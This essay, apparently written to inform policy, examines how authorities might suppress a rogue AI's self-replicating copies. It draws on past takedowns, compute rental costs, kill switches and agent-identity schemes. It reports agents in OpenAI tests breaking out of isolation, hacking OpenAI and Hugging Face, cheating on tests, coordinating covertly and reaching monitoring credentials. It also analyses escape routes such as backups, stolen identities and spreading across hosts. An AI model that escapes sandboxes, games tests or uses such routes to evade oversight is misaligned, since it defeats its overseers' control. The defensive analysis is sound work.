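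This seemed to support targeting leaders. If criminal networks are scale-free, arresting street dealers resembles random loss, and arresting the people everyone deals with should break the network. Some police data show a scale-free structure. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence* describes a network of 23,666 people from federal investigations, and its largest connected part was roughly scale-free.

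But 18 per cent of 10,000 nodes is 1,800, and even the internet map broke apart only after losing nearly 190. The result supports removing many hubs, not killing one leader. A leader may not even be a hub. Bin Laden communicated largely by courier, so a map of his contacts would have shown few links. The simulations also did not replace lost nodes or add new links.

### Networks that repair themselves

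Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), summarised in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), added repair to a simulation of a real criminal network. They combined Dutch police intelligence from 2008 to 2012 with arrest records from the same region, kept only the people involved in growing cannabis, and mapped the trade as a chain of roles. Coordinators and the owners of shops selling growing equipment held the chain together. Specialists, such as those who tampered with the electricity supply, were also hard to replace.

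The study tested five ways of choosing whom to remove. Two selected people by their position in the network, two by their skills or role, and one at random. After each attack, the network repaired itself by forming new links under one of three rules.

None of the five strategies worked. In some simulations the network became more efficient, probably because it had been badly organised and the losses led to better connections. Attacks did more damage to recently formed networks, which agrees with what Price and Jordan found about young terrorist groups.

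Duijn and his colleagues still saw a use for sustained pressure, because they expected a more efficient network to become more visible to the police over time, which would help investigators identify replacements. A later Dutch study, *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), suggests that networks may instead become less visible. It used police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 to simulate people who repeatedly choose whether to commit crimes and whom to work with, weighing profit against risk. In the simulation, arresting those who connected otherwise separate people reduced crime at first, but the network adapted and the effect faded. Some interventions left more crime and fewer links for the police to see.

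The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes networks under pressure reorganising into smaller, more specialised groups. The researchers fitted their model to the links in the police data but simulated the arrests. The results of both studies depend on how realistic their repair rules are, as the disagreement about visibility shows.

*The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated attacks on a darknet market, using records of 16,847 drug deals between 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked when the attack was large. When the attack reached only a small part of the network, removing many poorly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals prevented more deals.

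A network can also recover without replacing the exact part it lost. EncroChat sold modified phones that criminals used for encrypted messaging, and European police secretly read millions of these messages until the company noticed in June 2020. The operation led to more than 800 arrests. Many customers moved to a rival, Sky ECC, according to Abu Nowar (2026) in *You Killed the Tool. Not the Problem*. By February 2021, police were also monitoring about 70,000 Sky ECC users. Abu Nowar argues that analysts should ask what a group still needs to do, because looking for a new EncroChat could make them miss other ways of doing it.

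### A simple model of replacement

Suppose each copy of a program makes new copies at a rate *b* per day, and the authorities eliminate each copy at a rate *d* per day. If *b* is 0.10, a copy makes another every ten days on average. The same model could describe terrorist cells that recruit and train new cells.

If *d* is at least as large as *b*, the authorities will eventually eliminate every copy. If *b* is larger, the number of copies tends to grow, but a run of early losses can still wipe them out.

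Let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing that happens to the copy is either elimination, with a chance of *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with a chance of *b*/(*b* + *d*). Once it has copied itself there are two family lines, and the chance that both die out is *q*². So:

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

When *b* is larger than *d*, the solution that applies is *q* = *d*/*b*. With *n* copies at the start, all *n* lines must die out, so the chance of losing every copy is (*d*/*b*)^*n*.

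With *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.08, a single copy has an 80 per cent chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance that all of them die out is about 11 per cent, and with thirty it is about 0.1 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how many copies exist when enforcement begins. This may be one reason young groups are easier to destroy.

Eliminating every copy may also take a long time. If the authorities raise *d* to 0.10, equal to *b*, thirty copies are certain to die out eventually, but it takes about 430 days to reach a 50% chance that all have gone. At *d* = 0.12, it takes about 105 days.

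### Sweeps, backups and other complications

The most important thing the model leaves out is simultaneous removal. It treats each elimination as a separate event, so the surviving copies always have time to replace the lost one. The table shows the chance that every copy is eventually lost if the authorities instead begin with a sweep that hits many copies on the same day, after which the daily rates return to 0.10 and 0.08.

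| Copies at the start | No sweep | Sweep catches each copy with a 50% chance | Sweep catches each copy with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 74% |

A sweep that catches half of thirty copies achieves little. One that catches 95 per cent will usually miss at least one copy, but the few survivors are likely to die out if the ordinary daily pressure continues after the sweep. Without that pressure, any survivor could rebuild the whole population.

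These figures are correct only if the sweep catches each copy independently. If all thirty run at one hosting company, a single court order might remove them all. If five of them are in a country that refuses to cooperate, repeating the sweep elsewhere will not reach them.

A stored backup can restart the system after every running copy is gone, which the model doesn't include. At the same rates, a restart from a single copy has a 20 per cent chance of lasting, so the chance that ten such restarts all fail is only 11 per cent. But a person or another program has to load the backup onto a working machine, so the authorities can also try to find whoever, or whatever, would do that.

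The model also keeps *b* constant however many copies there are. Real copies may run out of machines or the money to pay for them, and a security update might block every copy at once. A program can also survive in thousands of places without succeeding, if few people use it. Software that outlived action against its makers provides evidence on all of this.

### File-sharing sites

The Pirate Bay helps people find and download films, music and software, mostly without paying. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men connected with the site, but it stayed online. In December 2014 Swedish police seized its servers. The site held only an index that helped users' computers find one another, not the films themselves, so it was small and easy to copy. A rival, Isohunt, released software that let anyone run a version of the site, and hundreds of copies soon appeared. The original returned after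 about seven weeks.

File-sharing had recovered long before then. Excipio, a company that tracks piracy, counted roughly 101 million internet addresses sharing files the day before the raid. The number fell to about 95 million and was back to about 100 million within four days.

The police shutdown of kino.to, a popular German streaming site, in June 2011 had a larger effect. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert (2015), in *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, measured it using records of people's web visits. Over the following four weeks, the site's users cut their use of unlicensed films by about 30 per cent, but their use of licensed services rose by only 2.5 per cent. The decline didn't last. New sites took over and split the audience, so a second operation would have had to close more sites to reach as many people.

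British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites rather than closing the sites. Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of these orders in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. In 2012 the orders covered only The Pirate Bay, and its users moved to other pirate sites or found ways around the block, but didn't use legal services more. In 2013 providers blocked 19 major sites at about the same time, and affected users increased their visits to paid streaming services by 8 per cent on average. After providers blocked a further 53 sites in 2014, the increase was between 7 and 12 per cent.

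These three rounds are unusually good evidence for acting against many targets at once, because all three used the same method in the same country. Legal services may have become more attractive between 2012 and 2014, but the researchers compared heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites, which should remove much of that effect. The researchers measured changes over months, so their results can't show how long the benefit lasted.

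Closing a single site can also work if the site holds something that others can't easily copy. Megaupload stored about 25 petabytes of its users' files on its own servers. Anyone could have written a similar website in a few weeks, but users would have had to upload the files again. US authorities shut Megaupload down in January 2012. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Michael Smith (2014) compared countries where the site had been more and less popular, and estimated that the closure raised major film studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

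### Mirai

Mirai is malicious software that takes over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a list of factory-set passwords. Its operators use the captured devices to flood websites with traffic. Mirai runs only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removes it. But thousands of other infected devices are constantly searching for new ones to infect, and a camera that still has its original password may be infected again within minutes.

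Manos Antonakakis and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, at first doubling about every 75 minutes. In late September 2016, Paras Jha, who co-wrote Mirai, published the source code on a hackers' forum, which let other criminals build their own versions. The researchers identified 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, so seizing one set would have left the other 32 working.

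Mirai infections peaked at about 600,000 in November 2016 and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. They probably fell because companies fixed some of the vulnerable devices and rival versions competed for the rest. The convictions came too late to explain the drop, since Jha and his two partners didn't plead guilty until December 2017. The three men avoided prison after helping the FBI with other investigations.

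Their punishment may have stopped them from committing further crimes, and their help was useful to investigators, but neither removed the published code. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported an attack of 29.7 terabits per second by Aisuru, a network of infected devices that descends from Mirai. That was nearly fifty times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on the journalist Brian Krebs.

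Fixing vulnerable devices works better than removing copies of Mirai, because Mirai then replaces lost copies more slowly. Since 2024, British law has banned manufacturers from selling connected devices with easily guessed default passwords. Old cameras and those abroad remain vulnerable, so the number of devices Mirai can infect will shrink only slowly.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum and other public blockchains that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user proves to the program that they know one of the codes, without revealing which, and withdraws the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people each have a deposit in the pool, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money is leaving. In 2020, the developers gave up the power to change the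 program.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had used the program to launder more than $7 billion. Dutch police arrested one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions, and a court sentenced him in 2024 to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running throughout.

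Use still fell sharply. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that weekly transactions on Ethereum were 72 per cent lower on average after the sanctions, in data to the end of 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a fall of more than 90 per cent within a month on each of three blockchains, with no real recovery by June 2025.

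The lower figure is probably the better measure of the lasting decline, because the starting point Cristodaro and his co-authors use seems closer to a peak than an average. They say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but they count only 201,751 deposits in over five years. At 3,800 a week, Tornado Cash would have reached that total in about a year.

Several things besides fear of prosecution reduced use. The main websites for reaching the program disappeared, some exchanges blocked money from it, and popular digital wallets disabled access or showed warnings. Many of these companies also served users of the other two blockchains, which may explain why use fell there too. A mixing service also becomes less useful as people leave. If the number of deposits in a pool drops from 1,000 to 100, the chance of correctly guessing which deposit a withdrawal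 came from rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, which gives the remaining users a reason to leave.

The studies disagree about how much the pools refilled. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools shrank after the announcement and then refilled, except for the one that takes 100-ether deposits. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and continued to shrink. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their own data leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, only about a quarter less than the little over 200,000 before the sanctions, so the pools probably did refill to a large extent.

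Ethereum relied heavily on a few specialised operators, called builders, who decide which transactions go into each new block of the record. Twelve of them assembled about 79 per cent of blocks. After a court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then assembled over half of the blocks that still contained them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship was fragile, although Tornado Cash transactions never stopped going through.

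A hostile takeover did less harm to Tornado Cash than the sanctions. In May 2023 an attacker gained control of the votes that govern the project. The price of its voting token fell by 40 per cent, then recovered after he gave up control. After the sanctions, the price fell by about 60 per cent within days and hadn't recovered by the end of 2023. Whoever controlled the votes couldn't alter the pools, so taking the top position gave little power over the part of the project people used.

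### Recovery after the sanctions

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that unchangeable programs of this kind are not "property" that the Treasury can sanction, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but the prosecution of another developer, Roman Storm, continued. That August a jury convicted him of one charge connected with transmitting money but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal.

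Use has since recovered, but only some measures have passed their old peaks. The blockchain analysis company Bitquery found that yearly deposits were 6.2 per cent above their old peak and the money held in the pools was 47 per cent above its previous record. But the value passing through was only 62 per cent of its old peak, and the number of users was 67 per cent of its peak.

A large pool may also give its users less privacy if a few people own most of the deposits. When Tornado Cash held a record $1.5 billion, DL News reported that a few very rich depositors were responsible for much of the increase. If one person owns 900 of the 1,000 deposits in a pool, an investigator who can identify that person's withdrawals can ignore them, leaving the other users hidden among only 100 deposits.

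Some of the demand had moved elsewhere. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* found that by 2025 nearly half of mixing took place on newer networks connected to Ethereum. NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did* gives the Centre's totals for all the mixers it studied: about 16,000 transactions in 2023, 21,000 in 2024 and 32,000 in 2025. Railgun, a rival mixer, handled 71 per cent of the volume, and Tornado Cash about 25 per cent of the transactions in 2025. The Centre's totals are better evidence of the trend than of the amount. They must leave out many transactions, because Brownworth and colleagues' averages imply over 33,000 Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals per year after the sanctions.

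Railgun checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, so laundering could become harder if users move there, even though total mixing is growing. Other services may not run such checks. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* estimates that mixers on all blockchains received more than $3 billion a quarter in 2021, about $1 billion for much of 2023 and 2024, and about $2.7 billion in 2025. Tornado Cash's share fell from roughly half to 16 per cent after the sanctions and then recovered. Cryptocurrency prices also collapsed in 2022 and later rose again, so imposing and lifting the sanctions can't fully explain the fall and rise in dollar amounts.

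### Why some effects lasted longer

The British blocking orders are the clearest case in which acting against many sites at once made a difference. Blocking one site only inconvenienced its users, while blocking 19 made some users turn to legal services. Acting against many sites isn't always enough, however. After police seized 48 denial-of-service sites at once in December 2022, the number of attacks soon recovered, partly because two large services had escaped seizure.

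How hard something is to rebuild helps to explain which closures mattered. The Pirate Bay's index and Mirai's code are small files that anyone can copy easily. Megaupload's store of films was hard to rebuild because millions of people had supplied it. LockBit's reputation was also hard to rebuild.

Tornado Cash lost none of its code, but it had one of the longest declines. The sanctions drove away users and the companies that connected them to the program, and each user who left reduced the privacy of those who stayed. Nothing similar happened to The Pirate Bay, whose users could find the same films elsewhere. Much of the mixing on Tornado Cash returned once the legal threat had eased and prices had risen.

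People did most of the rebuilding in these cases. They put The Pirate Bay back online, adapted Mirai's code and opened new mixing services, usually because they wanted money or free films. Mirai could find new devices by itself, but it couldn't write a new version when manufacturers fixed the flaw it relied on. A capable AI system might do that work itself, so its replacement rate would depend less on human helpers.

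## What a rogue AI's copies cannot do without

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that an AI system able to rebuild itself without human help would still need machines to run on, and that most suitable machines belong to someone who expects payment. Most software costs almost nothing to run once written, but a large language model needs a lot of computation for everything it writes, and therefore chips, electricity and money. Ball considers this need for computation the only limit on the number of AI agents that comes from the technology itself, and people would have to create most of the others.

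The authorities may not need to frighten or imprison a rogue AI's copies if they can cut off something that every copy has to buy. This is the best reply to the view that copyable AI escapes enforcement.

### What one copy costs to run

Kimi K3 is a useful example because anyone can download its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it in July 2026. In the company's own tests, it matched some of the leading American models of the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026), it needs about 1.4 to 1.5 terabytes of memory, so few organisations can run it at scale. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, about one forty-fifth as much.

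vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. The similar B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight of them for a day cost 8 × $10.85 × 24, or about $2,083. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on sixteen older chips instead, which would cost more.

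Smaller models are much cheaper to run. The table uses the same November rents and takes the hardware for its last two rows from GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*.

| Model | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | $2,083 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 H200 | $2,642 |
| Kimi K2.6, compressed | 8 H100 | $566 |
| A small coding model | 1 H100 | $71 |

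A patient renter might pay less. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median rent for the newest chips at $5.45 an hour, which would halve the first figure, but that median includes gaming cards far too small for Kimi K3.

One set of chips can run many copies at once, because the copies can share the weights in its memory. The cost of running the system therefore depends mainly on how many separate places it runs in and how much computing it does in each.

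| Separate sites running Kimi K3 | B300 chips | Rent per day | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $2,083 | $760,000 |
| 10 | 80 | $20,832 | $7.6 million |
| 100 | 800 | $208,320 | $76 million |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $2.1 million | $760 million |

A system can run many copies cheaply at one site, but a single court order or power cut may then stop them all. Spreading them across many sites is safer but much more expensive. A $1 million ransom that would pay for one site for 480 days would cover a hundred sites for less than five days.

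Rent also limits how fast the system can replace the sites it loses. Suppose each site earns $2,500 a day and has $417 left after rent. It would then need 35 days to save a week's rent for a new site. If the authorities closed sites after less than 35 days on average, the system would eventually die out. If each site earned $5,000 a day, it could fund a new one every five days, and the authorities would have to close sites seven times as fast.

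### Ways around the bill

Criminals already break into other people's machines to generate cryptocurrency, and a rogue AI could use the same methods to run itself without paying for computing power. But the owner of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips loses about $2,000 a day while somebody else is using it, which is a good reason to investigate. The server's electricity use is also hard to hide outside a data centre, because it draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes.

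Chip rents may fall too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia's advanced chips in recent weeks. A company with idle servers may ask fewer questions about a customer who pays on time. But prices for three of the four chips that EconoTimes tracked rose in the week to 28 November.

Storage is a bigger gap in the argument, because Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive that costs almost nothing to keep. Cutting off a rogue AI's money can stop it from acting but can't destroy its backups, so the authorities would have to keep watching for a restart.

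### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got around the restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding answers to their test problems. Agents that were supposed to work alone also found a way to leave messages for one another and began to divide the work, though no human had told them to. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

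The agents acted far outside their limits, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Ball points out that the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere or look for replacement machines, and that somebody could have shut down the hardware as a last resort. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

But OpenAI could stop the agents only once it knew what they were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand how serious it was. The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came on 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. By then the agents could read credentials belonging to one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools.

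### What a shutdown order can reach

OpenAI now has software that reads its models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It plans to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. In November it reported that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

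A fast kill switch is of little use if nobody notices the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

All these systems work by sending an order to machines the company controls, so they can't stop a copy of the weights running on someone else's server. Moonshot, for example, can't switch off a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. A company can still cut off an agent that reaches its model over the internet, because the model runs on the company's own chips. A rogue system built on one of the strongest closed models would therefore have to steal the model's weights to escape the company's control.

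Some kill switches cut off an AI agent's access instead of shutting down its hardware. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and permissions an agent needs. This can stop an agent that relies on its owner's accounts, but not one that has opened its own.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. If a rogue AI was using such chips, the authorities could disable them anywhere by letting their licences expire. The think tank says that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against skilled attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to agree to require it. Chips already in use would keep working without a licence unless somebody could add the licence check later.

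### Identifying and blacklisting agents

Ball wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent worked for a person, businesses could trace it to that person, who would be responsible for its actions. An agent with no owner would have an identifier of its own. If it committed a crime, legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with it, and the authorities would freeze its assets.

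Under Ball's scheme, law-abiding agents without owners could keep trading, but he would restrict some of their activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers. People could post anonymously on social media, but nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. He admits that nobody is close to building such a system, and he expects an attempt led by the US government would probably fail.

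A rogue AI's copies would need false identities. A Social Security number belongs to one person with one body, but an agent would probably prove its identity with a secret key, which fifty copies could share. An agent might also buy a stolen identity or pay a person to pose as its owner.

If a new identity costs $500, the threat of losing the old one won't prevent a $10,000 fraud. Blacklisting works better when an identity takes time to build. Drug sellers who changed their names after the Hansa operation lost the reviews that had brought them customers. Businesses could put new agents at a similar disadvantage by allowing them only small transactions or asking them for a deposit, although this would also burden honest newcomers.

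Identity checks are probably most useful where agents rent chips. A rogue AI has to keep paying for chips, and far fewer companies rent out eight B300s than accept online payments.

Ball also considers blacklisting a whole model family, meaning a model and its close variants. In his thought experiment, one agent's crime would lead to a ban on every ownerless agent running the same model, including innocent ones. He says the threshold would probably have to be much higher than one crime.

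Suppose 10,000 such agents run the same model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a crime in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one commits a crime that year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A law-abiding agent would probably be banned within the year whatever it did, so the threat would give it little reason to behave well. Someone who wanted to ruin a rival's model could also get one copy to commit a crime.

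Ball argues for punishing whole model families on the grounds that AI agents will soon do most of the research at AI companies, and the threat of a family-wide ban would give them a reason to make future versions of themselves behave well. This assumes the agents care what happens to those versions. Investigators would also need to know which model an agent was running, and a criminal could slightly retrain an open model and present it as a new one.

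Ball thinks it would be a mistake to outlaw all agents without owners, though he expects governments to be tempted to. Agents that can't earn money lawfully still have to pay for their chips, so a ban would push them towards crime. He compares a ban to the war on drugs, which worsened many of the drug trade's problems.

A ban on hiring rogue AI agents might cut their income without creating much of a black market for their work. Drug prohibition created a black market because buyers had no legal way to get what they wanted. People who want code written or documents translated can legally use an AI that works for an identifiable company, so they have little reason to break the law by hiring one that doesn't.

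Lawful income could also make the problem larger, because an agent that earns more than its rent can pay for new copies, and a large population is much harder to eliminate than a small one. Ball's warning applies best to agents that already exist and are good at crime. A ban makes more sense if it mainly discourages people from releasing agents, but Ball has met wealthy people who say they intend to release them anyway.

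### Whether sameness is a weakness

Punishing a whole family of copies for one copy's crime would be easier to justify if that crime showed what the others were likely to do. Copies that behave alike would also be easier to fight, because whatever worked against one should work against the rest.

The July incident is some evidence that similar agents go wrong in similar circumstances. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, and none of its models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Investigators could look for patterns like this in a captured copy.

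A shared flaw could be even more useful to the authorities. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of finding a way to disable any particular model, such as a message that reliably makes it stop working. If all the copies run the same model, the authorities have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the whole system. If the system uses five unrelated models, the chance of finding a flaw in all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent.

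If police offer a hundred gang members a deal, some will probably accept and others refuse, but a hundred nearly identical copies of an AI might almost all respond the same way. The authorities could try different terms on a captured copy before making the offer to the rest. Criminals could use the same method to find out how to recruit the copies.

The incident also shows how differently copies can behave. Some agents joined the group on the message board, while others saw that it was hacking real systems and refused. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after another posted a message telling it to go. Several models were involved, which may explain some of the differences, but most of the activity came from one model.

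Circumstances also made a large difference. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test and found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack its systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A captured copy may therefore behave well in a police laboratory even if it behaves badly in the system it came from. Investigators would need its instructions, its records and the messages it received, as well as its weights.

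Copies will also diverge if they keep different records or retrain themselves. Ball expects some groups to combine models from different companies and run on dozens of cloud services, so that no single flaw or provider could stop them all.

But agents that differ may have different goals, and investigators could set them against each other, as police did with LockBit's affiliates. Even the agents in July got in one another's way, and some complained that others had ignored their requests to pause. They were also too ready to follow instructions from agents they didn't know, which would help investigators send false orders. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should prevent a repeat of the incident, but it would also make a stolen copy harder to deceive.

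### Rewarding lawful agents

Ball's scheme would let law-abiding agents earn money openly. Like the property rights Salib and Goldstein propose, this would give an agent something to lose even if it didn't mind losing one of its copies.

How well this works depends on how much lawful work pays. In the earlier example, a site that earned $2,500 a day kept $417 of it after rent, or about $152,000 a year. If a crime carries a 20 per cent chance of losing a year's surplus, the expected loss is about $30,000, which could deter a $20,000 fraud but not a $50,000 one.

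Ball himself expects competition to drive the price of routine work down until agents can barely cover their costs. An agent that earns almost no surplus has little to lose by turning to crime. His proposal might then need to offer an extra reward, such as cheap computing power for registered agents with a good record. The authorities would probably have to limit how many copies each agent could make with that computing power, because otherwise they would be subsidizing the growth they wanted to control.

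### Liability for people who host and release agents

A hosting company is easier to punish than a rogue AI. It has an address and property, and it has taken money from the AI. A law could require the company to check who is renting many advanced chips and make it pay for harm if it doesn't.

Suppose a company earns $2,083 a day renting chips to a suspicious customer. If it has a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, its expected loss is $100,000, or 48 days of rent. That would deter a company that expected the customer to stay for a month, but perhaps not one that expected a year. Larger fines would help only if the company could pay them. The rule also shouldn't punish a company that made reasonable checks and was deceived, or few companies would want to rent out chips.

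Hosting providers in other countries might ignore the law. Sarı's index covers 75 providers, and a rogue AI needs only one that doesn't vet its customers. But even partial enforcement could force copies onto fewer providers, which would make them less secure, since ten sites with the same careless provider are less secure than ten sites with different ones.

Ball thinks deliberately releasing agents without owners may one day count as a crime, but he doesn't believe regulation can prevent them from appearing. He even suggests more open models might help people defend themselves. They could do so by powering software that finds and fixes security flaws, but open weights also remove one obstacle for a rogue system, because it no longer has to steal a model.

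RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American specialists in three rounds in early 2025. They doubted that most of the 11 types of legal measure were feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew from one round to the next. They answered well before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed some minds.

### Last-resort options

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose options that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide, against an AI that threatened humanity or the survival of the US government.

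The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the chips might survive. A windowless metal-sided building cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses could do more harm to the power grid that people depend on than to the chips, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate.

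The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for copies to spread or work together. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- **Withdrawing the routes.** Large networks tell each other where to send data. If all the biggest networks withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
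- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.
- **Cutting the connections.** Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. It wouldn't stop all of it, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned cables, and many private and satellite links.

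Any of these would badly disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. A shutdown would also leave every existing copy in place, and people would have to find and delete the copies without the internet. Copies might struggle to earn money or pay rent during a long shutdown, but the authorities would also lose much of their ability to trace payments.

Vermeer's third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for its copies and delete them. The hunters could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But the hunters might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of them as well. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other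 two options, though still highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should focus on prevention and agree on plans before a crisis. RAND has also rehearsed such a crisis in four exercises, in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

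Vermeer's pessimism applies to the worst case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks both are probably essential to a wider strategy. He also assumed that the AI could survive without people to maintain its machines, whereas an AI that still has to rent chips every day is much more vulnerable.

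### Facts that would settle the dispute

The most important unknown is how much suitable computing power nobody is monitoring. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and the authorities can't account for 1 per cent of them. Those 100,000 chips could run Kimi K3 at 12,500 separate sites. If the authorities could account for all but 1,000 chips, the remaining chips could run it at only 125 sites.

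Governments already struggle to keep track of chips. In November EconoTimes reported that documents filed in China linked a site in Shanghai to a rack of 72 GB300 chips, enough for nine such sites, and had renewed questions about export controls. A regular count of advanced chips, checked by random inspections, would show how many are unaccounted for.

The size of the smallest model that can support itself also matters. GLM-5.2 copied itself in Anthropic's simplified tests. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, needs eight H200 chips, according to GMI Cloud, which would cost about $1,321 a day. If only models of that size can earn money and avoid detection, watching data centres could be very effective. If a model that fits on one gaming card can do the same, a rogue AI could hide on millions of home computers, much as Mirai hid on cameras.

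GMI Cloud recommends one small model as a coding agent, but this recommendation doesn't show whether the model could run a business, open accounts and move to a new server when the old one shuts down. Researchers could give these tasks to models of different sizes and report the smallest model that completes them all. They would need to repeat the tests often, because small models keep improving.

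The tests should also measure profit. Researchers could give supervised agents a small budget and let them look for lawful work, then compare their earnings with the rent for their chips. If most lose money, rogue agents would depend on crime or human sponsors, which investigators could look for. If most make a comfortable profit, money would limit rogue agents much less, and stopping them would depend more on whether hosting companies know who their customers are.
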